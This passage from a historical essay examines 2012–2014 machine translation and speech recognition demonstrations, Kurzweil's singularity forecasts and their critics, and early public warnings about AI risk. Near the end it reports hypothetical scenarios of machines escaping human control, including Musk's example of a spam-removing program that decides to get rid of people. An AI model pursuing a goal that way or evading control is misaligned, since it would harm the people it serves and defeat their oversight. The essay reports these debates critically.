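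The Switchboard results support the percentage better than the fractions. The fall in the error rate from 27.4% to 18.5% is a 33% cut, but it is a change from one wrong word in 3.6 to one in 5.4. On an easier set of recordings, the rate fell from 23.6% to 16.1%, or from one word in 4.2 to one in 6.2. Rashid may have had newer results. Microsoft later said further work had raised the gain to 42%, and a cut that size from 25% would leave 14.5%, about one word in seven.

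Such numbers may not apply to speech in general. Rashid said the best earlier systems had an error rate of 20–25% "on arbitrary speech", but Google's earlier system had an error rate of 52.3% on YouTube videos, according to Hinton and colleagues. The deep network at first reduced this by 4.7 percentage points, a relative cut of 9%, and still got nearly half the words wrong. On Google's voice searches and dictated messages, where people speak briefly and on fairly predictable subjects, the relative cut was 23% and the new error rate was 12.3%.

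Microsoft's history of the project also gives a misleading percentage, saying that an early experiment improved the accuracy of recognition "by 16 percent". In that experiment, which used voice searches on Microsoft's Bing, the share of sentences with no mistakes rose from 63.8% to 69.6%, a gain of 5.8 percentage points, or 9% of the earlier accuracy. The 16% is the reduction in the share of sentences with mistakes, from 36.2% to 30.4%.

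For translation, it matters a lot whether a whole sentence is right. If errors are independent of each other, the chance that the recogniser gets all ten words of a ten-word sentence right is

(1 − word error rate)¹⁰

If errors are independent, a system that gets one word in 4.5 wrong will get a ten-word sentence entirely right about 8% of the time (0.778¹⁰). With one word in 7.5 wrong, the figure is about 24% (0.867¹⁰). So a 40% reduction in wrong words roughly triples the number of perfect sentences. This is one reason a technology that has improved steadily for years can seem to arrive all at once, since people notice when sentences start to come out right. A sudden gain in the machine's usefulness is therefore not good evidence of a sudden gain in its abilities.

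The independence assumption is too simple, because errors tend to cluster around noise and unfamiliar names, and one misheard word can cause the language model to get the next one wrong. With the same word error rate, clustering would produce more perfect sentences than the formula predicts, and more badly garbled ones. Either way, many sentences would reach the translation system with a mistake, and the system would add its own. Some of these mistakes are harmless, such as "a" for "the", but others, such as "can" for "can't", reverse the meaning.

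The Tianjin demonstration was an easier test than ordinary speech because it had one speaker, who paused between sentences, and the translation system was fitted to his subject. Language Log's *Speech-to-speech translation*, a linguistics blog post published soon after Rashid's, warned against taking any demonstration at face value, because companies script and rehearse them. Its writer knew this from helping to start a similar English–Spanish system at Bell Labs for the 1992 world's fair in Seville. In the comments, a translator who had watched a video of the lecture reported that the Chinese text on the screen before the computer began to speak had far more errors and was much less natural than the sentences it spoke. This is one viewer's impression, and short, slow sentences are easier to translate anyway, but it suggests that the eight spoken sentences were not typical of the system.

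The same post called the demonstration evolutionary, not revolutionary. All three technologies had been in development for decades, and a seven-year project on "interpreting telephony", started by a Japanese institute in 1986, had ended without a practical system. The writer thought a well-informed researcher from the late 1980s would have admired how cleverly engineers had improved familiar methods, but would not have been baffled. This is compatible with Rashid's claim that recognition had seen its most dramatic change since 1979, because speech researchers celebrated gains of two percentage points, and by that standard the deep networks were a very large step.

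### Skype Translator and Nadella's remark

On 27 May 2014, at the Code Conference in California, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, introduced Skype Translator. Gurdeep Pall, the head of Skype, then spoke in English on a video call with a German colleague, Diana Heinrichs. After each turn, the program paused slightly, then showed the translation on screen and spoke it in a synthetic voice. eWeek's *Microsoft Previews Skype Real-Time Translation Tech* (2014) reported some minor grammatical errors, and MacRumors' *Microsoft Demos Skype Translation Tool* (2014) reported that German speakers in the audience thought the translation "pretty good" but not perfect. Atlanta Black Star pointed out that the voice, unlike the one in 2012, was not the speaker's own.

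Conversation is harder to translate than a lecture. People hesitate and rephrase partway through a sentence, and speech has no punctuation. Translation programs need sentences to work on, so Skype Translator had to remove the false starts and guess where each sentence ended. In Microsoft's account, Arul Menezes, who led the translation team, said that a system built for written text "works very poorly with spoken language". His team had spent much of the previous year working on this mismatch between speech and writing. It also needed recordings of natural conversation, which are hard to get. One group had started with 24 hours of them, and the team looked at social-media posts for examples of slang.

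Microsoft released a preview of its speech translator for English and Spanish on 15 December 2014. Dillow (2014), in *Microsoft puts a wrecking ball to the language barrier*, reported that about 50,000 Skype users had access to it. Dillow, in Manhattan, used it to talk about the weather with a man in Madrid, and found the conversation seamless apart from a few hiccups. Vikram Dendi of Microsoft had noticed that people who blame a text translator for its mistakes will work with a speech translator to make themselves understood. This makes such trials weak evidence of how well the program translates, because the people on the call were repairing some of its errors.

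Nadella's introduction got as much attention as the call. He said that if you teach the system English and then Mandarin, it becomes better at English, and if you then teach it Spanish, it "gets great at both Mandarin and English". He called this transfer learning and said that "none of us know exactly why" it happens. According to CIO's *A major mystery behind Microsoft's 'brain-like' speech-to-speech translator*, he also said, "It's magical." He described the system as "brain-like in the sense of its capability to learn".

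The closest published work from Microsoft is a 2013 paper on speech recognition, *Cross-language Knowledge Transfer using Multilingual Deep Neural Network with Shared Hidden Layers*, in which Huang, Li and colleagues built one network for several languages. The languages shared the network's hidden layers, but each had its own output layer. Training on a recording adjusted the weights of the shared layers and of that language's output layer, so the shared layers learned from every recording. Sharing makes sense because people all have much the same mouths and throats, so a feature that detects a hiss or a vowel in one language is often useful in another.

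The shared network made 3–5% fewer errors in every language it covered than networks trained on only one language. The researchers then reused its hidden layers for languages it had not been trained on, and errors fell by 6–28%, even when the new language belonged to a different family.

These figures are all relative. If a recogniser gets 150 words in 1,000 of English wrong, a reduction of 3–5% saves between five and eight of them. That is worth having in a product, but few users would notice it, and "great" overstates it. The gains were larger for new languages, which can benefit a lot when their networks start from layers trained on other languages. Languages already in a shared network help each other only a little, and Nadella seems to have conflated the two effects. In both cases, the improvement is in recognising speech sounds. The paper did not test whether training a network on Mandarin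 also improved its handling of English grammar or word meanings.

The effect was also less mysterious than he suggested. Ghoshal, Swietojanski and Renals (2013), at the University of Edinburgh, predicted that hidden layers would transfer between languages because they detect general features, and confirmed this with seven languages from three families. At Google, Heigold, Vanhoucke and colleagues trained a shared network on about 10,000 hours of speech in eleven languages and dialects, most of them Romance (*Multilingual Acoustic Models Using Distributed Deep Neural Networks*). Errors fell by an average of 7% for languages with little data and 2% for those with plenty. The word error rate dropped from 21.8% to 20.5% for European Portuguese, which had 100 hours of recordings, and from 31.1% to 30.7% for Brazilian Portuguese, which had 1,450 hours.

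This pattern fits one of the explanations the Google researchers listed. A network with few recordings to learn from tends to memorise their peculiarities, and adding recordings in other languages makes that harder. The researchers also suggested that some features are easier to learn from one language than from another. They could not tell from their experiments how much each mechanism contributed, so the word "exactly" was fair enough. But Nadella's audience heard that a machine was getting cleverer for unknown reasons, although several groups had published plausible explanations the year before.

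### Star Trek, the brain and the missing singularity

Microsoft supplied most of the comparisons that the press used. Rashid ended his post with the hope that people might not have to wait until the 22nd century for something like the universal translator in *Star Trek*, and McKnight repeated the comparison in *We’re One Step Closer To Star Trek’s Universal Translator*. Pall also made it in his post on Skype Translator, and eWeek repeated it. In the same post, Pall admitted that it was "early days for this technology". Readers of Language Log traced the idea of such a device to a "Language Rectifier" in Hugo Gernsback's 1911 science-fiction story *Ralph 124C 41+*.

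Unlike HAL or Skynet, the universal translator of science fiction is a tool with no plans of its own, so referring to it in an article gave little reason to discuss people losing control of machines or merging with them.

The comparison with the brain could more easily have linked the demonstrations to a singularity, and it grew stronger as it spread. Rashid had written that deep neural networks were "patterned after human brain behavior". Owano told readers that they recognised sound "the way the brain does". By 10 November the Telegraph was describing a translation tool that worked like a human brain. A Language Log writer objected to Rashid's wording because they did not believe anyone knew of brain behaviour that corresponds to these learning methods. Microsoft's Li Deng later made a narrower claim, that many parts of the brain are also arranged in many layers. This structural similarity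 does not establish whether a recogniser with seven layers has anything else in common with a person.

Microsoft's researchers talked freely about magic and science fiction, but they promised better products and fewer language barriers. Neither Rashid nor Pall mentioned the singularity, and the word does not appear in Owano's report or in eWeek's.

KQED's article had already linked translation to the singularity, but as an argument against Kurzweil. Its writer recalled a 1954 demonstration in which a computer translated 49 sentences, mostly about chemistry, with a vocabulary of 250 words. The researchers said they would solve the general problem in three to five years, but progress was much slower and sponsors cut the funding. In the writer's view, translation, like most of AI, had improved in a few sudden steps separated by long, slow periods, and so did not follow Kurzweil's exponential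 curve. This is a good objection if the curve is meant to describe what computers can do as well as how fast hardware improves. The Tianjin demonstration fits the writer's description fairly well, since speech recognition took one big step after three decades of gradual gains, but a single step cannot show whether the next will come sooner.

### Kurzweil's forecast for translation

In June 2011, Nataly Kelly, who wrote about the language industry, asked Kurzweil about the future of translation. In HuffPost's *Ray Kurzweil on Translation Technology*, he predicted that machines would translate as well as people by 2029. The interview does not use the word "singularity", but 2029 is also the year he gave for human-level AI. He connected the two himself, calling command of language "the epitome of human intelligence" and saying that this was why Turing had based his test on it.

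Kurzweil added that "even the best translators can't fully translate literature", and that reading a book in the original would remain better. This caveat makes his forecast easier to fulfil, because a machine could lose some of a poem's effect and still match a human translator. He did not expect translators to lose their jobs. He compared them to musicians, whose unions feared the synthesiser in the 1980s but who ended up doing more with it.

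Kurzweil had also predicted earlier, in *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, that spoken-language translation would be common by 2019. When Kelly asked about it, he said that applications existed but were not quite common yet, and that "it all depends on the level of quality you're looking for". That is reasonable, but a forecast that doesn't specify the quality is hard to get wrong. By November 2012, a commenter on Language Log had described how his son spoke an English question into an ordinary Android phone and heard it in acceptable Dutch about five seconds later.

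Kurzweil approved of the statistical method. He had written about the work of Franz Och, who later led the development of Google Translate, because Och used large amounts of data instead of trying to write down all the rules of a language. Kurzweil expected quality to keep rising as the databases grew. This is hard to reconcile with his view of language as the height of intelligence, because if translation requires intelligence, more data for the same method should not be enough.

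When Google hired Kurzweil in December 2012, Kelly connected the appointment with Och's work. In *Google, Kurzweil, and the information transformation age* (2012), she argued that Google could not make the world's information accessible to everyone without translation, and that the news was "far more important than most people realize". She imagined that the technology might go well beyond languages, turning academic jargon into local slang, or a young football player's chant into the whisper of an Albanian grandmother.

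Slashdot's *Why Google Hired Ray Kurzweil* (2012) summarised the article, and its readers brought up the singularity. One said that turning jargon into slang is a problem of cognition as much as language, because the program would have to understand in some sense what the speaker meant. Another thought that Google's growing store of facts about the world would provide the framework for an "autonomous intellect", leaving only the question of how to make it self-aware. A third replied that the singularity did not require self-awareness, since people might reach it by expanding their own intelligence. A fourth called the singularity a "scam", and said that speech researchers had been making the same grand promises for about thirty years.

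## The view that the advances led towards a welcome singularity

Kurzweil (2001) argued for a welcome singularity in the essay *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, ten years before Watson played *Jeopardy!*, and he fitted later advances in machine learning into that argument as they occurred. He had good evidence that computing was getting cheaper at an accelerating rate. He had much less evidence for his explanation of where the software for human-level AI would come from, and his critics concentrated on that explanation.

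### From cheap computing to human-level AI

Kurzweil based the law of accelerating returns on feedback. People use each generation of tools to build the next, as when engineers design chips on computers, so better tools bring the next improvement sooner. A technology that works also attracts money, which speeds up its progress further. Any single method eventually reaches its limit, and Kurzweil expected the shrinking of transistors on flat chips to do so by 2019. But he argued that engineers look harder for a replacement as a method nears its limit. Each method improves slowly, then fast, then hardly at all, and successive methods together produce one long exponential curve.

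He also gave a small mathematical model. Let V be the computing power that a dollar buys and W the accumulated knowledge of how to build computers. Kurzweil assumed that V is proportional to W, and that people add to W at a rate proportional to V. Together these give

dW/dt = k × W

where k is a constant, so knowledge and computing power both grow exponentially, like savings at compound interest. If spending on computers grows exponentially as well, the growth rate itself rises. (The formula Kurzweil printed for this second case simplifies to an exponent in t², which grows more slowly than his assumptions imply.)

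The model's prediction depends heavily on the assumption that V is proportional to W. If doubling computing power takes four times the knowledge instead of twice, V is proportional to the square root of W, and computing power grows only linearly. We can't determine from the model which assumption is true, so we have to use historical data.

Kurzweil plotted the computing speed that $1,000 would buy, using 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. That speed doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and every year by the time he wrote. The trend had continued through changes from electromechanical calculators to relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. This is a strong reply to the view that the trend must end when one kind of chip does, but weak support for his claim that the law applies to "all of technology". A reviewer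 on the forum LessWrong, in *Review of Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, suspected him of cherry-picking, since he does not mention the many technologies that have broken the law.

Kurzweil estimated the brain's computing speed by multiplying 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second in each connection, which gives 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second. If the true figure is a thousand times higher, computers need ten more doublings to match it, or about ten more years at one doubling a year. The hardware forecast therefore doesn't depend much on the accuracy of the brain estimate.

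Kurzweil called hardware "a necessary but not sufficient condition", and in Edge's *One Half an Argument*, a reply to the computer scientist Jaron Lanier, he expected the software to take about ten years longer. He thought the brain was the most promising source for that software. He said brain scanners were improving exponentially too, and that researchers could work out what each region does and write programs that do the same. He cited Lloyd Watts's model of part of the hearing system, which could locate and identify sounds in real time.

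Kurzweil expected a machine that reached the human level to surpass it immediately, because what one machine has learned can be copied to others. In his example from machine learning, researchers had spent years training one computer to recognise speech, using thousands of hours of recordings, and anyone could now download the trained patterns in seconds. Any trained network can be copied in this way, whether or not the rest of his argument is right.

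### Why early progress should look small

People who hold this view expect early results to be unimpressive. The Christian Science Monitor's *Progress at light speed* quotes Kurzweil as saying that exponential growth "looks like nothing is happening, and then suddenly you get this explosion". He told the Computer History Museum (2013) that our brains make straight-line predictions because our ancestors had to guess where a moving animal would be next.

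His favourite case was the Human Genome Project, which researchers planned to finish in 15 years. According to the Long Now Foundation (2005), he said that sceptics thought they were being proved right at year ten. A simplified project that doubles its output every year and finishes at the end of year 15 would be only about 3% complete at the end of year ten.

| Year | Share of the work done that year | Total done |
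|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.05% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 1.6% | 3.1% |
| 13 | 12.5% | 25% |
| 14 | 25% | 50% |
| 15 | 50% | 100% |

At the end of year ten, somebody who assumes that the pace will stay the same expects the project to take another 62 years. If the pace keeps doubling, it will take only five, but if the doubling stops in year ten, the 62-year estimate is right. The record up to that point is the same in both cases, so a slow start is consistent with Kurzweil's view but is not evidence for it.

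Peter Diamandis, who founded Singularity University with Kurzweil, called this early stage deceptive. In *Bold* (2015), he and the journalist Steven Kotler used the example of Kodak's first digital camera, which had 0.01 megapixels. The first three doublings, to 0.02, 0.04 and 0.08, still look like zero on a graph, but the seventh passes one megapixel.

The machine-learning results of 2012 don't fit the pattern of the 0.01-megapixel camera, because accuracy can't keep doubling as megapixels can. The cat network classified 15.8% of the ImageNet photographs correctly, and that figure can double only twice without exceeding 100%. Researchers can keep halving the error rate, but the data on computing costs don't show how often they will.

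The same reasoning led Kurzweil to claim that the twenty-first century would bring roughly 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. He assumed that the rate doubles every decade. Counting each decade at its final rate gives his total, while smooth doubling gives a little under 15,000 years. Both numbers are hard to interpret because progress in general has no unit.

### A brain made of pattern recognisers

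By 2012 Kurzweil thought he knew what the software should look like. In *How to Create a Mind*, he argued that the neocortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, consists of some 300 million pattern recognisers that share one general design. Each is made of about 100 neurons and recognises one pattern. The recognisers form a hierarchy. When someone reads the word "apple", low-level recognisers respond to a slanting line or a crossbar, and their outputs feed a recogniser for the letter A. The letter recognisers feed a recogniser for the word. Signals also travel downwards, so after A, P, P and L, the recogniser for E needs less evidence and will respond to a smudged E. He thought the same kind of recogniser, much higher in the hierarchy, recognises that a remark is funny.

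If he is right, copying the brain becomes far easier, because engineers have to understand only one device and the rules for connecting its copies, instead of 300 million different parts. Deep learning seemed to support him, since deep networks also build up features layer by layer, and a unit in Google's network had come to respond to cats.

Deep neural networks loosely resemble Kurzweil's theory of the neocortex. Kurzweil preferred a layered version of the hidden Markov model, which he had used in speech recognition, whereas the big gains in speech came when researchers used neural networks for part of the hidden Markov system's work. Those networks learn by passing errors back through every layer, a step his theory lacks. Their success is good evidence that layers of learned features help a machine to recognise things, but little evidence that the neocortex works by the same rules.

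Watson mattered to Kurzweil because it had learned from documents, without programmers typing in each fact, and could handle wordplay. In a newspaper column about the book, the science writer Matt Ridley recalled that Watson had recognised a long, tiresome speech by a frothy pie topping as a "meringue harangue". Some critics said that Watson had only done statistics. Kurzweil replied that the recognisers in the brain also work by statistics, so if that rules out understanding, people don't understand anything either. His reply refutes the idea that statistics and understanding exclude each other, but it can't show that Watson's statistics were the kind that produce understanding.

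Reviewers were less impressed by the theory of the neocortex. Prospect's *Delusions of a “besotted technophile”* remarked that the theory conveniently had the brain working like the voice-recognition software Kurzweil had invented years before. Christof Koch, chief scientific officer of the Allen Institute for Brain Science, attacked the book in Science, and a blogger enjoyed his review enough to write Scientific American's *Neuroquotes of the Month...Maybe the Year*.

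### Merging with machines

In February 2014 Carole Cadwalladr interviewed Kurzweil for the Guardian. He repeated his forecast for 2029 and said his job at Google was to make computers understand language. He had defended the view that Watson could understand language in the book, but he acknowledged in the interview that it missed the implications of what it read. For example, it did not recognize that when John sells his red Volvo to Mary, the car changes owners. He said Watson read poorly but made up for it by reading an enormous amount. He wanted to teach a computer to recognize such implications and then let it read tens of billions of pages.

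Kurzweil also told Cadwalladr that his views had not changed since 1999, but that everyone else's had moved towards them because people had now talked to Apple's Siri and seen Google's self-driving cars. He may well have been right about the public, but people who talk to a phone can tell that it has improved without being able to judge how much work remains.

He thought the outcome would be good mainly because he expected people to merge with the machines. In a TED talk the following month, he predicted that in the 2030s tiny robots in the brain's blood vessels would connect the neocortex to computers on the internet. On his theory, this would add more pattern recognisers at the top of the hierarchy. When our ancestors' brains grew larger, the extra neocortex gave them language and art, and he expected the next enlargement to have a comparable effect, without a skull to limit it. *Machines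 of Loving Grace* (2025), a critical account, quotes his estimate that merging would multiply human intelligence a billion times. It traces his interest in the subject to his father's death at 57 and to his complaint that a person is software for which "we have no backup".

If people become the superintelligence, they have less reason to fear it. In his 2001 essay, Kurzweil wrote that progress "will literally get out of our control", and that the new intelligences would act as "transcendent servants" to people who stayed unenhanced, using a trivial part of their power to satisfy those people's wishes. He argued that these intelligences would derive from human designs and carry on human civilisation. That may be so, but it is a hope about their motives, and the cost of computing and the structure of the neocortex are not evidence for it.

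Diamandis emphasized material benefits more. In *Abundance* (2012), he and Kotler argued that rapidly improving technologies could supply everyone with clean water, food, energy, education and health care within a generation. AI is only one of these technologies, and most of the benefits would not require machines more intelligent than humans.

Google's leaders were also optimistic, but more careful. Eric Schmidt, its chief executive, said in 2010 that computers would augment people by doing what people do badly. At TED in March 2014, Larry Page described the cat network and DeepMind's game-playing program with excitement, and asked his audience to imagine that kind of intelligence applied to their schedules. A few months later, his co-founder Sergey Brin told the investor Vinod Khosla that people should assume machines would one day reason and think better than humans. None of the three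 used the word "singularity" in these remarks, and Brin, who came closest to the idea, gave no date.

### The complexity brake

In October 2011, shortly before that year's Singularity Summit, Paul Allen and Mark Greaves published *The Singularity Isn't Near* in MIT Technology Review. Allen had co-founded Microsoft, and Greaves was a computer scientist who worked for him. *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* (2011), a blog post, reprinted long extracts from their article and from Kurzweil's reply.

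Allen and Greaves wrote that the law of accelerating returns is not a physical law, and that such laws "will work until they don't". Their main objection was about software. As AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* reconstructs it, human-level AI requires a detailed scientific understanding of the brain, a way of duplicating brains, or an equivalent built from scratch. Allen and Greaves thought none of these would be available by 2045.

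They expected the science to be slow because of what they called the complexity brake. The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011) quotes their explanation that understanding the brain's structure "is getting harder as we learn more". They did not think duplication would get around this. Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* repeated their comparison with birds, in which a complete diagram of the anatomy is not enough to simulate flight without knowing how the parts work together. On building an equivalent from scratch, they pointed out that AI programs were brittle, since a program that plays excellent chess can't use its skill in other games.

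The complexity brake could completely cancel the exponential growth. If researchers' tools double in power every year and each step towards understanding the brain takes the same amount of work, the number of steps per year doubles too. But if each step takes twice as much work as the last, the rate stays at one step a year. Skepticblog's *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity* (2010) had already used this difference against Kurzweil's favourite example, the decoding of the genome. The last tenth of the genome was no harder to decode than the first, but neuroscientists keep finding new levels of complexity in the brain. Neither Allen and Greaves nor Kurzweil measured how fast the difficulty grows, although their disagreement about dates depends on it.

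Kurzweil answered within a week in *Kurzweil responds* (Kurzweil, 2011). He complained that his critics seemed not to have read his 2005 book, since they cited only his 2001 essay. He had some grounds for annoyance, because even the essay accepts that hardware isn't enough. His critics had also objected that his law was not a physical law. He replied that nobody can predict the path of a single gas particle, yet the laws of thermodynamics predict the behaviour of the gas very precisely. In the same way, he argued, individual inventions are unpredictable but the overall trend is smooth. He added that the trend in vacuum tubes did stop, but transistors took over.

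These are good answers about the price of computing, but they don't address the objection about software, for which Kurzweil had no comparable curve. He came closest in *How to Create a Mind*, where he returned to the dispute and cited a production-planning problem from a report to the US president. In 1988 a computer would have needed 82 years to solve the problem, and by 2003 it took about a minute. Faster processors accounted for a factor of roughly 1,000 and better algorithms for a factor of 43,000. So software can improve even faster than hardware. But the programmers knew exactly what they wanted the program to compute, and Allen and Greaves doubted that anyone knew this for human thought.

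Allen and Greaves had said that every structure in the brain is unique. Kurzweil's best argument in reply was that the brain's inborn design has to fit in the genome, which comes to tens of millions of bytes without its repetitions. The brain has around 100 trillion connections, so most of its wiring must repeat a few patterns. (He put the number of pattern recognisers at about a billion here, and reduced it to 300 million in the book a year later.) The genome's size does limit how much design there is to discover, but the design could still be hard to discover, because the genome is more like a recipe than a diagram, and even a short recipe can be very difficult to work out from the finished dish.

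Everything else in an adult brain comes from experience, and Kurzweil noted that AI systems can learn too. He could have added that nobody at Google had to understand how people recognise cats before a network learned to do it. If learning can replace understanding in general, the complexity brake slows neuroscience but has little effect on AI. Allen and Greaves ruled this out because existing programs were brittle, but they did not explain why future programs would stay brittle.

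In 2001 Kurzweil had written that copying a particular person's brain would not require understanding all of its higher-level processes. He now gave up one possible way around the brake by denying that he wanted to simulate a whole brain "bottom up" without understanding what its parts do. Overcoming Bias' *Kurzweil Rejects Ems* pointed out that he and his critics now agreed on this. Cannon's *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand* (2011) argued instead that scanners let people simulate systems they do not understand.

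In the extracts in *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen*, Allen and Greaves supposed that a singularity "might one day occur" and denied only that it was near.

### Is the brain computable?

Miguel Nicolelis, a neuroscientist at Duke University who connects brains to machines, went much further than Allen and Greaves. In February 2013, he called the singularity "a bunch of hot air" and said that "the brain is not computable and no engineering can reproduce it" (Genetic Literacy Project, *The brain is not computable*, 2013). He reasoned that consciousness comes from unpredictable interactions among billions of cells, and compared it to the stock market, which nobody can compute in advance.

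A process can be unpredictable and still be computable, however. For example, a pocket calculator can take a number x between 0 and 1, replace it with 4x(1 − x), and repeat. Starting from 0.2, this gives 0.64, then 0.9216, then about 0.289. But a small error in the starting number roughly doubles at each step, so anyone who knows that number to only seven decimal places can't forecast the thirtieth result. A simulated brain might drift away from its original in the same way and still think well, since it only has to behave like a brain, not do exactly what the original would do.

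Kurzweil had dealt with a version of this problem in 2001, when he described an experiment in San Diego in which researchers connected electronic neurons to neurons from spiny lobsters. The mixed network went through the same chaotic phase as a living one and then settled into the same kind of stable pattern. A lobster circuit is too small to support broad generalisations, but the experiment shows that chaotic behaviour alone need not stop engineers from imitating neurons.

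Nicolelis later made a stronger argument with the mathematician Ronald Cicurel. In Singularity Weblog's *Miguel Nicolelis and Ronald Cicurel*, they proposed that brains handle a kind of information that no digital computer can, however fast, and listed 23 predictions that others could use to test their theory. If they are right, Kurzweil's plan to copy the brain's methods in software fails. Their theory would not rule out a machine that reached high intelligence by some other method, or undermine Good's argument about what such a machine might do next.

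Nicolelis expected people to absorb more and more machinery into their bodies, which sounds much like Kurzweil's merger of humans and machines, but he thought the intelligence would stay in the living part.

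## The view that the advances were a warning

Allen and Greaves doubted that human-level AI would arrive soon, but other critics of Kurzweil thought it might well arrive and that people might not like the result. Good's hopes for an ultraintelligent machine had depended on it being docile, and these critics believed that nobody knew how to make it so. Between November 2012 and January 2015, the warning spread from a small circle of philosophers and programmers to Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and Bill Gates. Some of the people who gave the warning cited advances in machine learning, but their argument depends on those advances less than the news coverage suggested.

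### A research centre in Cambridge

In the summer of 2011, the philosopher Huw Price shared a taxi in Copenhagen with Jaan Tallinn, one of the engineers behind Skype. Tallinn told him that in his pessimistic moments he thought an AI accident was more likely to kill him than cancer or heart disease. Price was about to move to Cambridge, where he introduced Tallinn to the astronomer Martin Rees. On 25 November 2012 the University of Cambridge announced the three men's plan for a Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. They used "existential risks" to mean catastrophic dangers to the human species from its own technology. The founders' statement in The Kurzweil Library's *The Cambridge Project for Existential Risk* lists biotechnology, nanotechnology and extreme climate change as well as AI.

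Price said in the announcement that a time might come, this century or next, "when intelligence escapes the constraints of biology". The technical grounds were modest: AI for specific tasks was developing rapidly, "from financial trading to face recognition", and the power of computer chips was doubling every two years. The announcement also included Good's argument but left out his condition that the machine be docile, an odd omission for a centre that would study loss of control. Price used gorillas to explain how a machine could be dangerous without hating anyone. He said that people are not hostile to gorillas, but they run the environment to suit themselves, and the gorillas are dying out.

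Price (2013), in *Cambridge, Cabs and Copenhagen*, gave New York Times readers a fuller version. He mentioned the "singularity" once, as another name for the intelligence explosion, and cited no recent result in machine learning. He argued that human intelligence evolved under severe engineering limits, since the brain has to fit through a birth canal and run on about 1,000 calories a day. Machines do not share those limits, so in his view there is no obvious reason for them to stop at our level. He asked people who thought AI could never get that far to say where it would stop and, if a machine could do what a fish or an early mammal does, what biology did next that no machine could do.

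Anyone who thinks human-level AI is impossible will find that argument hard to answer. But a sceptic can accept every step of it and still expect human-level AI to take five hundred years. Price said that he had not seen a strong case for Tallinn's degree of pessimism and that he had no great expertise in the subject.

Hui (2012), in *Cambridge to study technology's risk to humans*, reported the plan soberly for the Associated Press. Price told her that people tended to regard the subject as "a flakey concern", but that dismissing it was dangerous when nobody knew how serious the risks were. The BBC's *Risk of robot uprising wiping out human race to be studied* turned this into a claim that it would be dangerous to dismiss "a potential robot uprising", under a picture of the Terminator. The same report quotes him as saying the machines would be "not malicious", so the headline and picture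 contradict his main point. HuffPost UK's *Robogeddon* promised an investigation of killer robots. Price had said that part of the danger was that serious researchers avoided a topic that sounded like science fiction, and such headlines probably gave them more reason to avoid it.

### Four scientists and a film

Hawking, Russell and colleagues (2014) used *Transcendence*, a film about a dying AI researcher that was still in cinemas, to introduce a warning about AI. In *Stephen Hawking*, an Independent article of 1 May whose headline named only the first of its four authors, the scientists wrote that it was tempting to dismiss highly intelligent machines as science fiction, but that doing so would be "potentially our worst mistake in history".

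Of all the warnings, this article links recent advances to the singularity most explicitly. It cites self-driving cars, Watson's victory at *Jeopardy!* and the phone assistants Siri, Google Now and Cortana, and calls them "merely symptoms of an IT arms race". A few sentences later, it gives Good's argument that machines could repeatedly improve their own design, "triggering what Vernor Vinge called a 'singularity'". The article uses the products as evidence that companies were investing heavily and that the field was moving fast. None of the products could design anything, and the article does not claim that they could. Its argument that machines could surpass people is based on physics, since no known law prevents matter from computing better than a brain does.

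They also wrote that the short-term effects of AI depend on who controls it, while "the long-term impact depends on whether it can be controlled at all". They complained that almost nobody was working on the long-term problem outside a few non-profit institutes, and named four, including the Cambridge centre. A notice from the University of Cambridge (2014) described the article as a call for more research and mentioned that Hawking, Russell and Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), sat on the centre's advisory board. The author notes in The Independent's *Stephen Hawking* do not mention these positions.

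Retellings made the machines more sinister. The article had mentioned Siri in a list of products, but TechRadar titled its piece *Stephen Hawking warns of a future where Siri is in control*. In April, a blogger named Wei quoted an earlier version of the text in a post titled *We should take Skynet seriously*, a reference to the *Terminator* films, which the article does not mention.

### Musk from June to November 2014

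Elon Musk, who ran the car maker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, made at least five public or semi-public remarks about AI in six months. On 17 June he told the television channel CNBC that he had invested in DeepMind and another AI company, Vicarious, to keep an eye on the technology rather than for the return. He mentioned *Terminator* himself, then said that people should "try to make sure the outcomes are good, not bad" (Fortune, 2017). Weiss (2014, *Elon Musk*) reported the interview under the first-person headline "I'm Afraid of a 'Terminator'-Like Catastrophe", which seems to be the magazine's own wording.

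In August, Musk used Twitter to recommend *Superintelligence*, a new book by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, and added that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes" (quoted in The Christian Science Monitor's *Will the machines take over*). By 8 October, when he spoke at a Vanity Fair conference in San Francisco, he was using technical terms. He said that a machine capable of "recursive self-improvement" would have a very bad effect if its "utility function", the quantity it tries to maximise, was harmful to humanity. His example was a program for getting rid of spam that decides the best way is to get rid of people. The audience laughed, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk*. The headline of Geier (2014), *Elon Musk says your spam filter might kill you*, left out self-improvement, which was what distinguished Musk's imaginary program from existing spam filters.

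The best-known remark came on 24 October, at the centenary of MIT's aeronautics department. According to The Daily Dot's *Elon Musk compares artificial intelligence research to ‘summoning the demon’*, an audience member asked whether Musk planned to enter the field of AI. He answered that AI was probably "our biggest existential threat" and that "with artificial intelligence, we are summoning the demon". A press report on the Oxford Martin School's *Tesla boss Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence development is 'summoning the demon'* page said that he had called AI itself a demon. But he went on to mock overconfident developers by comparing them to the man in the story with the pentagram and the holy water, who is sure that he can control what he summons. Live Science's *Elon Musk* (2014) also quotes his one practical proposal, "some regulatory oversight, maybe at the national and international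 level".

In November 2014 a comment by Musk appeared briefly on the website Edge, below an essay in which the computer scientist Jaron Lanier argued that fears of AI were a myth. Musk wrote that progress was "close to exponential", and that nobody without direct exposure to groups like DeepMind could know how fast it was. "The risk of something seriously dangerous happening is in the five year timeframe," he wrote, or ten years "at most". A Reddit user saved an image of the comment before it disappeared. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Warns of 'Seriously Dangerous' Artificial Intelligence in 5 Years* reported that Musk's spokespeople had confirmed he wrote it in an email to Edge's publisher, John Brockman, and had not meant it for publication.

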